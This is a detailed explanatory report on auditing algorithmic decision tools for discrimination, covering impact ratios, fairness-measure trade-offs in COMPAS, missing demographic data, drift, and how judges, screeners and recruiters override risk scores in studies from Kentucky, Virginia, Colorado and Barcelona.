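Property assessment in Cook County, Illinois, gives some evidence of how much accuracy a complex model adds. The county assessor used to value homes for tax purposes with a separate linear regression for each township, plus manual adjustments. From 2021 the office introduced a machine-learning model with richer data, one area at a time. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) compared the assessed values with sale prices. In Chicago the average error fell from 40% to 28%. In the northern suburbs, where the old values were already fairly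 accurate, it fell only from 17.1% to 15.9%. In the southern suburbs the new model did no better than the previous reassessment, which had an average error of 26.7%.

The same model was very useful in one place and added almost nothing in another, which is a reason to test a tool everywhere an organisation uses it. The county also changed the model and the data at the same time, so we cannot tell from these figures how a simple regression would have performed with the richer data.

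Accuracy matters in discrimination law too. In the US, a company can defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group if it shows that the business needs the practice. Chien and colleagues explain that this defence fails if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve similar business objectives. A tool that performs no better than a simple rule is therefore hard to defend if the rule produces smaller disparities.

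Such alternatives are often available, because developers can usually build many models of similar accuracy that treat groups differently. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict total costs and another to predict active chronic conditions. The 3% of patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the illness model. The illness model's top 3% accounted for 14.8% of active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the cost model. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group under the cost model and 26.7% under the illness model. An auditor who tests only the vendor's chosen model will not discover such alternatives. But Chien and colleagues note that investigators still lack efficient methods of searching for less discriminatory models.

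### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that selects applicants outright, the impact ratio compares the share of each group that the tool selects, called the selection rate. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 129 of 500 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 25.8%, so B's impact ratio is 0.258 ÷ 0.30 = 0.86, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

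The ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants, so US courts typically also look at statistical significance, meaning how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. In this example, chance would do so about 9% of the time, which is above the conventional limit of 5%. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.86, but chance alone would almost never produce such a gap. If a small employer selected three of ten applicants from A and two of ten from B, the ratio would be 0.67, but this would be very weak evidence of a real disparity.

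Investigators also use regression analysis to compare people with similar qualifications or finances. New York State's financial regulator did this when customers complained that the Apple Card's credit decisions discriminated against women, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Such results depend on which factors the investigator holds constant. If past discrimination lowered a group's credit scores, comparing people with equal scores leaves out that part of the group's disadvantage.

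Many tools produce a score and leave the employer to decide how high a score an applicant needs. Under New York City's rules, auditors of these tools count the applicants who score above the median, as in Eightfold's audit, but few employers use the median as their cut-off. If two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 520 from the first and 480 from the second score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 come from the first group and 70 from the second, the ratio falls to 0.54. An auditor could reveal this larger disparity by reporting the ratio at several cut-offs, including the employer's.

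### When the auditor does not know who belongs to which group

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and some organisations never ask. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), calculate how much the missing answers could matter. Let *n* be the number of known applicants from a group, *s* the number of them whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between two limits:

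*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose 200 more people, whose group is unknown, applied in the earlier example. If all of them belonged to group B, its selection rate could be anywhere from 129/700, or 18.4%, to 329/700, or 47%. With A's rate held at 30%, B's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.57. At the upper end, B would be the most selected group and A would have a ratio of only 0.64. The reported 0.86 is compatible with a serious disadvantage for either group.

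These limits are deliberately extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If a third of them belong to B, as among the known applicants, the range narrows to between 0.76 and 1.15. An auditor can also count how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 50 of the 200 and A's rate stays at 30%, B's ratio must lie between 0.66 and 1.08, however many of the 200 belong to B. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish both the range and the selection rate of applicants who did not disclose their group.

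Another approach is to estimate each person's race from their surname and address using census data. Meta agreed to use a version of this method when it settled a US government case about its delivery of housing advertisements. The estimates are probabilities, so they add uncertainty to any disparity that an auditor calculates from them. But they may be necessary where organisations hold no data on race. Allstate, for instance, kept no record of its policyholders' race when customers sued it over allegedly discriminatory insurance prices.

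### What New York City's published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find under New York City's law from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, counting each combination of tool and job as a separate audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Demographic data were missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Where the researchers could calculate ranges, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. That figure fell to 28% if those applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

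The 53% and an earlier, more reassuring figure can both be right. The student investigators who searched employers' websites in late 2023 collected 13 distinct reports, and 96% of the impact ratios in them exceeded 0.8. That figure counts individual ratios, but the 53% counts audits with at least one low ratio, and each audit contains many. If an audit has 18 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 52%. This is only a rough comparison, because the two collections cover different audits and ratios within an audit are not really independent. The arithmetic also shows why a single low ratio for a small group may be due to chance.

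The data behind the ratios are a more serious problem. New York City's rules allow auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and pooling can hide a disparity. Suppose that at one employer the tool advances 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 50 of 200 from group B, a ratio of 0.5. At a second employer it advances 200 of 800 from A and 250 of 800 from B. The pooled records show 300 of 1,000 applicants advanced from each group, so both employers could publish a ratio of 1.0.

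Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue and Pfizer, published audits with some identical results, perhaps because the auditor had pooled their data.

Auditors may also use test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports were based on such data. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will usually give similar rates for every group, whatever the real tool does. In another report, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

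Auditors have considerable freedom even when they use real records. They may leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the omission, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They may also omit impact ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. The exemption has a statistical reason, since ratios for very small groups vary widely by chance, but it means an employer may never have to report on these groups. An auditor could instead combine several years of data until the numbers are large enough.

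Some auditors and vendors drew stronger conclusions than the data allowed. BABL AI judged that Eightfold's model met its standards in 2023 and 2024, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool in any respect. Clients' choices about which results to publish may explain this as much as the firm's standards do.

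### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

Impact ratios do not take into account whether the tool's predictions were correct. If an organisation later learns what happened to the people it scored, an auditor can compare the tool's errors as well. For a tool that predicts reoffending, the main measures are:

- The base rate (*p*) is the share of a group's members who reoffend.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool had flagged as high-risk.
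- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of those who do reoffend whom the tool had rated low-risk.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of those flagged as high-risk who do reoffend.

In 2016 ProPublica used such measures and data from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

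Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for Black and white defendants because similar shares of each group with that rating reoffended. Other critics of ProPublica showed that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool with equal predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any group:

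FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting. The base rate and the false negative rate determine how many people the tool flags correctly, and the predictive value then determines how many it flags wrongly. Dividing the number flagged wrongly by the number who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate. The table applies this to two imaginary groups with the same predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates.

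| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (0.5) | 300 (0.3) |
| Correctly flagged, with FNR of 0.4 | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged, with PPV of 0.6 | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 = 0.17 |

In both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend, so a flag is equally predictive in each. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group C as in group D.

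Adjusting the tool to remove one disparity between the groups creates another. If both groups had a false positive rate of 0.2 and a predictive value of 0.6, the tool would miss 70% of reoffenders in group C but 30% in group D. If the false positive and false negative rates were both 0.4 in each group, 60% of flagged people in C would reoffend but only 39% in D. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates of reoffending are equal or the predictions are perfect.

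The choice between the measures therefore depends on what the organisation does with the score. A judge may care most that a high-risk rating means the same for every defendant. Defendants who would not reoffend may care more about their chance of being punished for a wrong prediction. Chouldechova shows how group differences in that chance can affect sentences. Suppose that a high-risk rating brings a three-year sentence and a low-risk rating one year. Among people who will not reoffend, those in group C would serve about five and a half months longer on average than those in group D. If a high score brought help instead, as it did with the health-risk tool, the people the tool missed would be harmed.

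All these measures also depend on the outcome data. Records of reoffending include only the offences that the authorities detected, so they partly reflect which groups the police watch most closely. If the police are more likely to catch members of one group for the same conduct, that group's recorded base rate is too high, and a tool can appear equally reliable for both groups when it is not. In hiring, employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

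An audit law that requires all these measures to be equal across groups would usually be impossible to satisfy. If a law names no measure, the auditee can choose whichever one makes its tool look best. A law could require auditors to report all of them and require the deployer to state which it prioritized and why. None of these measures would address the complaint of New York prisoners who sued the state's parole board over its use of COMPAS. They alleged that the score left out their maturity and rehabilitation and so reduced younger prisoners' chances of release. The case ended in a settlement.

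### Matched testing and hidden proxies

Auditors can also use matched testing on software, comparing the scores of paired applications that differ only in a name or another sign of race or sex. If the tool gives consistent scores to identical applications, any difference between the pair must come from that sign, so matched testing is good evidence of whether a tool treats people differently because of a visible trait. The auditor needs no demographic data about real applicants and does not have to wait for outcomes.

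A matched-pair test, which compares records that differ only in race, would have found nothing wrong with the health-risk tool. The developer had excluded race from the inputs, so both patients in a pair would have received the same score. The disparity arose from costs and other records of past care, which the test keeps the same within each pair. Such inputs act as proxies because they differ systematically between groups, and they can carry a disparity into the score. Proxies can also pass from one tool to another. For example, a credit score that reflects past discrimination may feed into separate scores for insurance, housing and jobs.

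In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), Barach tries to extend the method to proxies. The auditor first divides the inputs into qualifications and "protected proxies", which include the protected traits themselves. The auditor then changes each applicant's protected proxies to the values typical of the advantaged group, leaves the qualifications unchanged and runs the tool again. The difference between the two scores shows how much the proxies raised or lowered the original. If the pass mark is 70, an applicant who scores 66 but would score 72 after the change was rejected because of the proxies. An applicant whose score rises from 40 to 52 lost more points, but would have been rejected anyway.

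This gives a human reviewer a list of specific decisions to reconsider, which an impact ratio cannot do. Barach tested the method on US census data, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful job application. Reviewing the method's top-ranked 5% of decisions would have identified 55% of the people the proxies had harmed. Choosing decisions by group membership would have identified 6%.

These results are weaker than they look because Barach counts a decision as biased if changing the listed proxies reverses it. The test therefore shows that the method ranks such reversals well, but not that it finds every unfair decision. The method misses any proxy that the auditor did not list. Even after the flagged decisions were corrected, the ratio of selection rates between groups was below the four-fifths threshold, because inputs that Barach classed as qualifications, such as education and weekly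 hours, were themselves correlated with the protected traits. Someone has to decide whether weekly hours are a fair measure of merit or a penalty on people who care for children, because a statistical test cannot settle that question.

Matched testing works best alongside a comparison of real outcomes. If matched pairs receive equal scores but real groups fare very differently, the auditor knows to look for the cause in the other inputs, the prediction target or the applicants' circumstances.

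### Drift

An audit describes a tool during the period its data cover, and disparities can change afterwards even if nobody changes the tool. In Cook County, the assessor's values stay fixed for three years while house prices move. The assessor's office had long assessed cheaper homes at a higher share of their market value than expensive ones, so their owners paid proportionally more tax. Suppose the assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $400,000. If the cheaper home's price then rises by 40% and the other's by 25%, the assessed values become 86% and 80% of the market prices. Relative to the expensive home, the cheaper one was over-assessed by 20% and is now over-assessed by about 7%, although neither assessment has changed.

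This happened in the county's southern suburbs between 2017 and 2022, when prices nearly doubled in the cheapest neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive. Liu measures unfairness by how steeply the ratio of assessed value to price falls as homes become more expensive. This slope went from −0.46 to −0.38, a reduction of nearly a fifth, before the county had changed any of its 2017 values. The new model, introduced in 2023, brought no detectable further improvement. Prices had stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new values there were too high. In Chicago, the same model had removed about half of the unfairness. An audit of one deployment could therefore credit or blame the model for changes in the housing market.

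Liu argues that auditors should follow "the market's clock" instead of the calendar. New York City requires an audit every year, and the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Neither rule ties the timing to changes in the population that the tool scores. The comparison with hiring is imperfect, because a hiring tool scores each new applicant afresh, whereas the assessor's values stay fixed. But a hiring tool can also become less accurate if a company starts recruiting at different universities or for different jobs, because patterns that the tool learned from earlier applicants may predict badly for some of the new ones.

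Even an on-time annual audit may not detect this. Some New York City employers and vendors that published reports for both 2023 and 2024 appear to have used data from the same period in both. A deployer could recalculate its selection rates every month at little cost, and a law could require a new audit whenever those rates or the mix of applicants changed by more than a set amount.

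## Testing how people use the tool's advice

A tool can recommend people from two groups at the same rate and still contribute to unequal decisions, because staff may follow its advice more often for one group than for the other. New York City's law requires an audit of the tool but not of the hiring process around it, so an auditor can comply without finding out whether staff do this.

### From recommendation to decision

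A group's final success rate is a sum with one term for each recommendation the tool can make. Each term multiplies how often the tool makes that recommendation for the group's members by how often staff then decide in their favour. For a hiring tool that either recommends or rejects each applicant, the sum has two terms:

final rate = (share recommended × share of those whom staff accept) + (share rejected × share of those whom staff rescue)

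Suppose the tool recommends 40% of group A and 40% of group B for an interview, but staff treat the two groups differently.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends | 40% | 40% |
| Staff accept, of those recommended | 90% | 75% |
| Staff rescue, of those rejected | 10% | 5% |
| Interviewed after a recommendation | 36% | 30% |
| Interviewed despite a rejection | 6% | 3% |
| Final rate | 42% | 33% |

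The tool's impact ratio is 1, but the ratio for the whole process is 33 ÷ 42, or 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. The entire gap of nine percentage points comes from overrides, which are staff decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation. Six of those points arise because staff turn down more of the B applicants the tool recommended, and three because they accept fewer of the B applicants it rejected.

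Often the tool and the staff both contribute to the gap. If the tool recommended only 30% of group B and staff behaved as before, B's final rate would be 26%, which is 16 points below A's. Giving B the same recommendation rate as A would close seven of those points, and having staff treat B as they treat A would close eight. The remaining point closes only if both change.

Override rates can differ between groups even when staff are not prejudiced. If group A's recommended applicants mostly score in the 90s and group B's in the 70s, staff who prefer high scores will accept fewer people from B even if they do not notice anyone's group. The auditor should therefore compare people with the same score, and then check whether staff had relevant information that the tool lacked, for example that an applicant's licence had expired.

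### What the auditor has to collect

The calculation needs a record of each recommendation alongside the decision that followed it. To explain the result, the auditor needs several other things:

- Reasons for overrides. An auditor can check "no driving licence" against the file, but can do little with "poor fit".
- Workload. A recruiter with 300 applications to clear in a day has little chance of noticing a wrong score.
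- The interface. Staff may see an exact score, a broad risk band or a ranked list, and they may see it before or after they read the file.
- Local thresholds. Two offices can use the same tool with different cut-offs.
- Later outcomes, such as job performance or reoffending, which help to show whether the overrides were improvements.

Vecchione and colleagues recount a dispute that shows why thresholds matter. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face-recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that it recommended a 99% confidence threshold for public safety uses, which the ACLU had ignored. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default setting of 80%. Many customers were probably not using the recommended threshold, so an audit at that threshold would not have shown how the product performed for them.

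Override logs can also miss some human influence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises ethnographic research in a police department and a criminal court, which found that tools tend to move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation. For example, an official who dislikes a tool's likely answer might change what they enter in the form. Auditors should therefore compare a sample of the inputs with the original files.

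A low override rate may mean that staff reached the same view independently, or that they are showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. An auditor can distinguish these by asking staff to record a judgement before they see the score, or by giving them old cases with deliberately altered scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a glitch created an accidental test of this kind by giving child-welfare screeners some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong.

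*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) discusses examiners who use AI to detect fraud against US federal agencies, and treats over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable result of making decisions under pressure. Ugale wants audit frameworks to cover how examiners use the scores as well as whether the model is accurate.

### Judges and risk scores

Some of the best evidence on overrides comes from American courts, though much of it concerns reforms more than a decade old. Kentucky's reform is especially informative because the state added a recommendation without changing how it calculated risk. Its tool gave defendants awaiting trial a score from 0 to 24, and judges learned only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) reports that about 90% of cases in early 2011 were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of these defendants without requiring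 money bail. In June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about half in the low and moderate bands. The law also required judges to consider the risk bands, which some had previously ignored. After accounting for this, the paper's 2025 version estimates that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow an official recommendation take less of the blame if the defendant commits another crime.

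The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. It raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the reform, Black and white defendants with the same scores had fared about equally. After it, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If every judge had followed the recommendations, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

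Most of this difference arose between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the reform, three-quarters of the racial difference in its effect disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants in their courts responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. An auditor who checked whether each judge treated Black and white defendants alike could therefore find little wrong in any courtroom and miss a large disparity across the state. The 2025 version focuses on the effect of recommendations and omits this racial analysis, so the result deserves more caution than the main finding.

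Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants on either side of the cut-off for a diversion recommendation. Those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and had sentences about 23% shorter. But judges diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) notes that Virginia's judges differed widely in their attitudes to the tool and in how well they understood it.

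When judges departed from the tool's advice, they tended to favor young defendants. They were six to seven percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same risk score and sentencing guideline. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool scored them as riskier, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. After the tool was introduced, the likelihood of incarceration rose by four percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. In a simulation in which judges always followed the tool, it rose by 15.

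The results on race were less clear. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, but could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. Disparities grew in the courts that relied on the tool most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high scores. The tool produced no overall fall in incarceration and no robust fall in reoffending, and the version of the paper published in 2024 reports no detectable gains on either measure.

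A separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions is more favourable to the tool. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that the tool's recommendations increased the likelihood of alternatives to incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. But judges disproportionately denied these alternatives to low-risk Black defendants, whereas Stevenson and Doleac had found no significant racial difference in that group.

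The study's lead author, Yi-Jen Ho, also argues that following the tool reduces reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the tool and the judge both favoured an alternative to incarceration, compared with about 26% when the judge overruled the tool and incarcerated the offender. But the judges may have imprisoned people who looked riskier in ways the tool did not record, so the comparison does not show that the overrides were mistakes.

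Other research suggests that override rates depend heavily on the decision-maker's situation:

- *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges seeking re-election are much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and return to normal shortly afterwards.
- US immigration officers almost never overrode their tool's recommendations to detain people, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, possibly because they had less independence than judges.
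- In a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, giving the score to the judge had little overall effect on decisions. But the trial involved only one judge.

Risk scores can also change how judges view facts that are not in the score. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice* describes an experiment with hypothetical defendants. Without risk information, judges had a 45.8% probability of incarcerating a relatively poor defendant and 59.5% for a richer one. With risk information, poverty made incarceration more likely, perhaps because judges had started to see poverty as a risk rather than an excuse. To detect such a change, an auditor must compare decisions made with the tool to similar decisions made without it.

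### Child-welfare screening

In Allegheny County, staff discretion reduced a disparity in the tool's output. The county's tool scores children reported as possibly abused or neglected, and call screeners decide which families to investigate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated high-risk.

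| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

If not being investigated counts as the favourable result, the impact ratio for Black children would be 0.64 for the tool alone and 0.88 for the actual decisions. An audit of the tool alone would have overstated the disparity that families experienced. However, the gap in actual decisions was almost the same before the county introduced the tool, so the screeners mainly prevented the tool from widening it.

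It is harder to say whether the screeners also made better decisions. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the screeners using it, by 4.5 percentage points. After the county supplied corrected data, the screeners were more accurate by two points. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not settle the question. They add that the tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care, which is not what the screeners are trying to judge, and that an investigation can itself affect that outcome.

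A randomised trial in a large Colorado county avoided some of these problems. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The tool rated each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years on a scale of 1 to 20. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to have their scores shown to the teams or withheld. They measured harm through hospital records, which neither the tool's developers nor the social workers controlled.

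Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). A broader index of harm, which combined six types of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The teams investigated about the same share of families as before.

The teams also did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The score mostly summarised a family's past contact with the agency, and the teams' notes suggest that this summary freed them to consider the new allegation in light of that history. An auditor who measured only how closely decisions tracked the scores would have concluded that the tool made almost no difference.

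The trial's evidence on race is weaker. Among children with below-median risk scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than other children to be investigated when the teams could not see the scores. When the teams could see them, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

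Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better on both safety and equity than the tool would have done alone. This estimate comes from a simulation, because the law did not allow the tool to decide by itself. The teams also worked in favourable conditions, since they knew what the tool measured, had information it lacked and had to decide unanimously. An official working alone through a long queue of cases may benefit much less from the same score.

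### The objection that audits see only one stage

Vecchione and colleagues argue that audits examine only a "thin slice" of a longer process. Traditional matched testing has the same weakness. Of more than 100 such studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and these found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. An employer that replaces a biased first screen with a fair tool could still leave the bias in its interviews. Vecchione and colleagues propose "end-to-end" audits, which would examine tools under the conditions in which people use them.

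Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that a tool's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. The evidence above from courts and child-welfare agencies gives this some support. But vendors can misuse this argument. When Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in the health-risk tool, its manufacturer replied that the score was only one of many pieces of information doctors had. Albright's results show that a recommendation can change decisions substantially even when the decision-maker has plenty of other information, so auditors still need to test the tool.

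Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, reports an end-to-end audit of Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches jobseekers with employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. It divided the process into seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
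4. TalentClue, a commercial platform, searches the candidate database.
5. The platform returns a set of profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal when the audit separated vacancies by pay and hours.

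| Group and type of vacancy | Shortlisting rate | Comparison group's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, under €15,000 | 9.53% | Men, 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Women, €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | Men, 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Women, over €24,000 | 6.74% | Men, 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Women, part-time | 12.12% | Men, 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Women, full-time | 9.00% | Men, 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Women aged 46–55 | 10.4% | Men aged 46–55, 13.3% | 0.78 |
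| Candidates from other EU countries | 5.80% | Spanish candidates, 10.27% | 0.56 |
| Candidates from outside the EU | 6.48% | Spanish candidates, 10.27% | 0.63 |
| Non-binary candidates | 3.51% | Men, 11.89% | 0.30 |

The vacancies matched to women's profiles also had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men's. The gap appeared within 15 of 20 sectors, so women's concentration in lower-paid sectors does not fully explain it. Candidates with a degree or other higher qualification were shortlisted about 40% less often than high-school graduates. This affected women more because they made up most of the candidates with these qualifications.

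The results by sex are the strongest because they rest on very large samples. Galdón-Clavell presents the figures on origin and non-binary candidates as indicative only. Origin was missing from 14.5% of records, and the audit had no information about language skills. The agency forwarded none of the 285 non-binary candidates to an employer, but at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, it would have forwarded only one or two. The data also contained nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The process may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

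The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the difference even if the ratio of women's rate to men's stayed the same. If there were equal numbers of men and women, that ratio rose from roughly 0.7 to 0.87, so women's relative position did improve, though the audit could not establish why.

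It also could not determine which stage caused the disparities. The agency did not record which keywords and filters the analysts used (the filters included sex and age), which profiles the platform left out, or the reasons for choosing a shortlist. Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates. The data did not include candidates' skills or experience, so some of the differences may reflect qualifications. An auditor needs the platform's recommendations, as well as the final rates, to calculate the terms that produced those rates.

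Galdón-Clavell argues that this system would have passed an audit under New York City's law because the overall hiring figures for men and women were nearly equal. This is not certain, because the audit would have examined the stage at which the tool was used, and the shortlisting ratio for 2017 was probably below 0.8. The audit would also have compared racial groups. But the law would not have required separate results by salary or working hours, which is where the remaining disparities were concentrated.

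The audit recommends that agencies log search terms and human interventions, and require access to a vendor's documentation before they buy. It also recommends continuous monitoring. From 2 December 2027, a date set by an amendment agreed in May 2026, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. In hiring, however, the deployer holds much of the data needed for this monitoring.

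### Whether human oversight legitimises flawed tools

Many governments respond to concerns about decision-support systems by requiring a human to make the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed tools look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

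The supreme courts of Indiana, in 2010, and Wisconsin, in 2016, accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges keep discretion over how to use them. The Wisconsin court acknowledged that COMPAS was imperfect. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* now bars decisions on matters such as bail, sentencing and parole "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The statute defines the tools it covers but not "involvement", so a judge who accepted every recommendation could presumably satisfy it.

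The main reply to Green is that discretion sometimes reduces disparities. Virginia's judges protected young defendants from much of the tool's effect, and Allegheny County's screeners kept the racial gap well below what the tool alone would have produced. But in Kentucky, discretion widened the gap. A legislature therefore cannot know in advance that people will correct a flawed tool, even though they can.

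Removing discretion would not reliably help either, since it would have reduced the racial gap in Kentucky and more than doubled it in Allegheny County. Limiting discretion may help where people make consistent mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes evidence that judges release defendants with a 75% predicted risk of crime at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. It also cites a study in which using a model's decisions only where judges made systematic mistakes produced better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Such comparisons depend on what counts as a mistake. A judge who releases a high-risk 19-year-old may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that prison would be unjust.

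Green would require agencies to show that a tool is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, with public review of this evidence before they adopt the tool. Colorado's trial is a good example of how to get the evidence, because the county randomly withheld the scores from some teams' cases. A small agency could not study thousands of children, but it could introduce a tool in one office before another or have staff decide old cases with and without the score.

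## Auditing for social justice and power

The tests described so far measure how well a tool predicts and how equally groups fare under it. Some critics argue that a tool can do well on all of these tests and still be unjust. The evidence supports some of their claims much better than others.

### Wrongs that fall on everyone

Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they might commit, partly because of a score that defendants could hardly understand or challenge. One could object that the state owes every defendant better treatment, or that jailing many people from one neighbourhood harms those who remain there. Neither objection depends on the tool scoring groups differently, so comparing the groups' scores cannot answer it.

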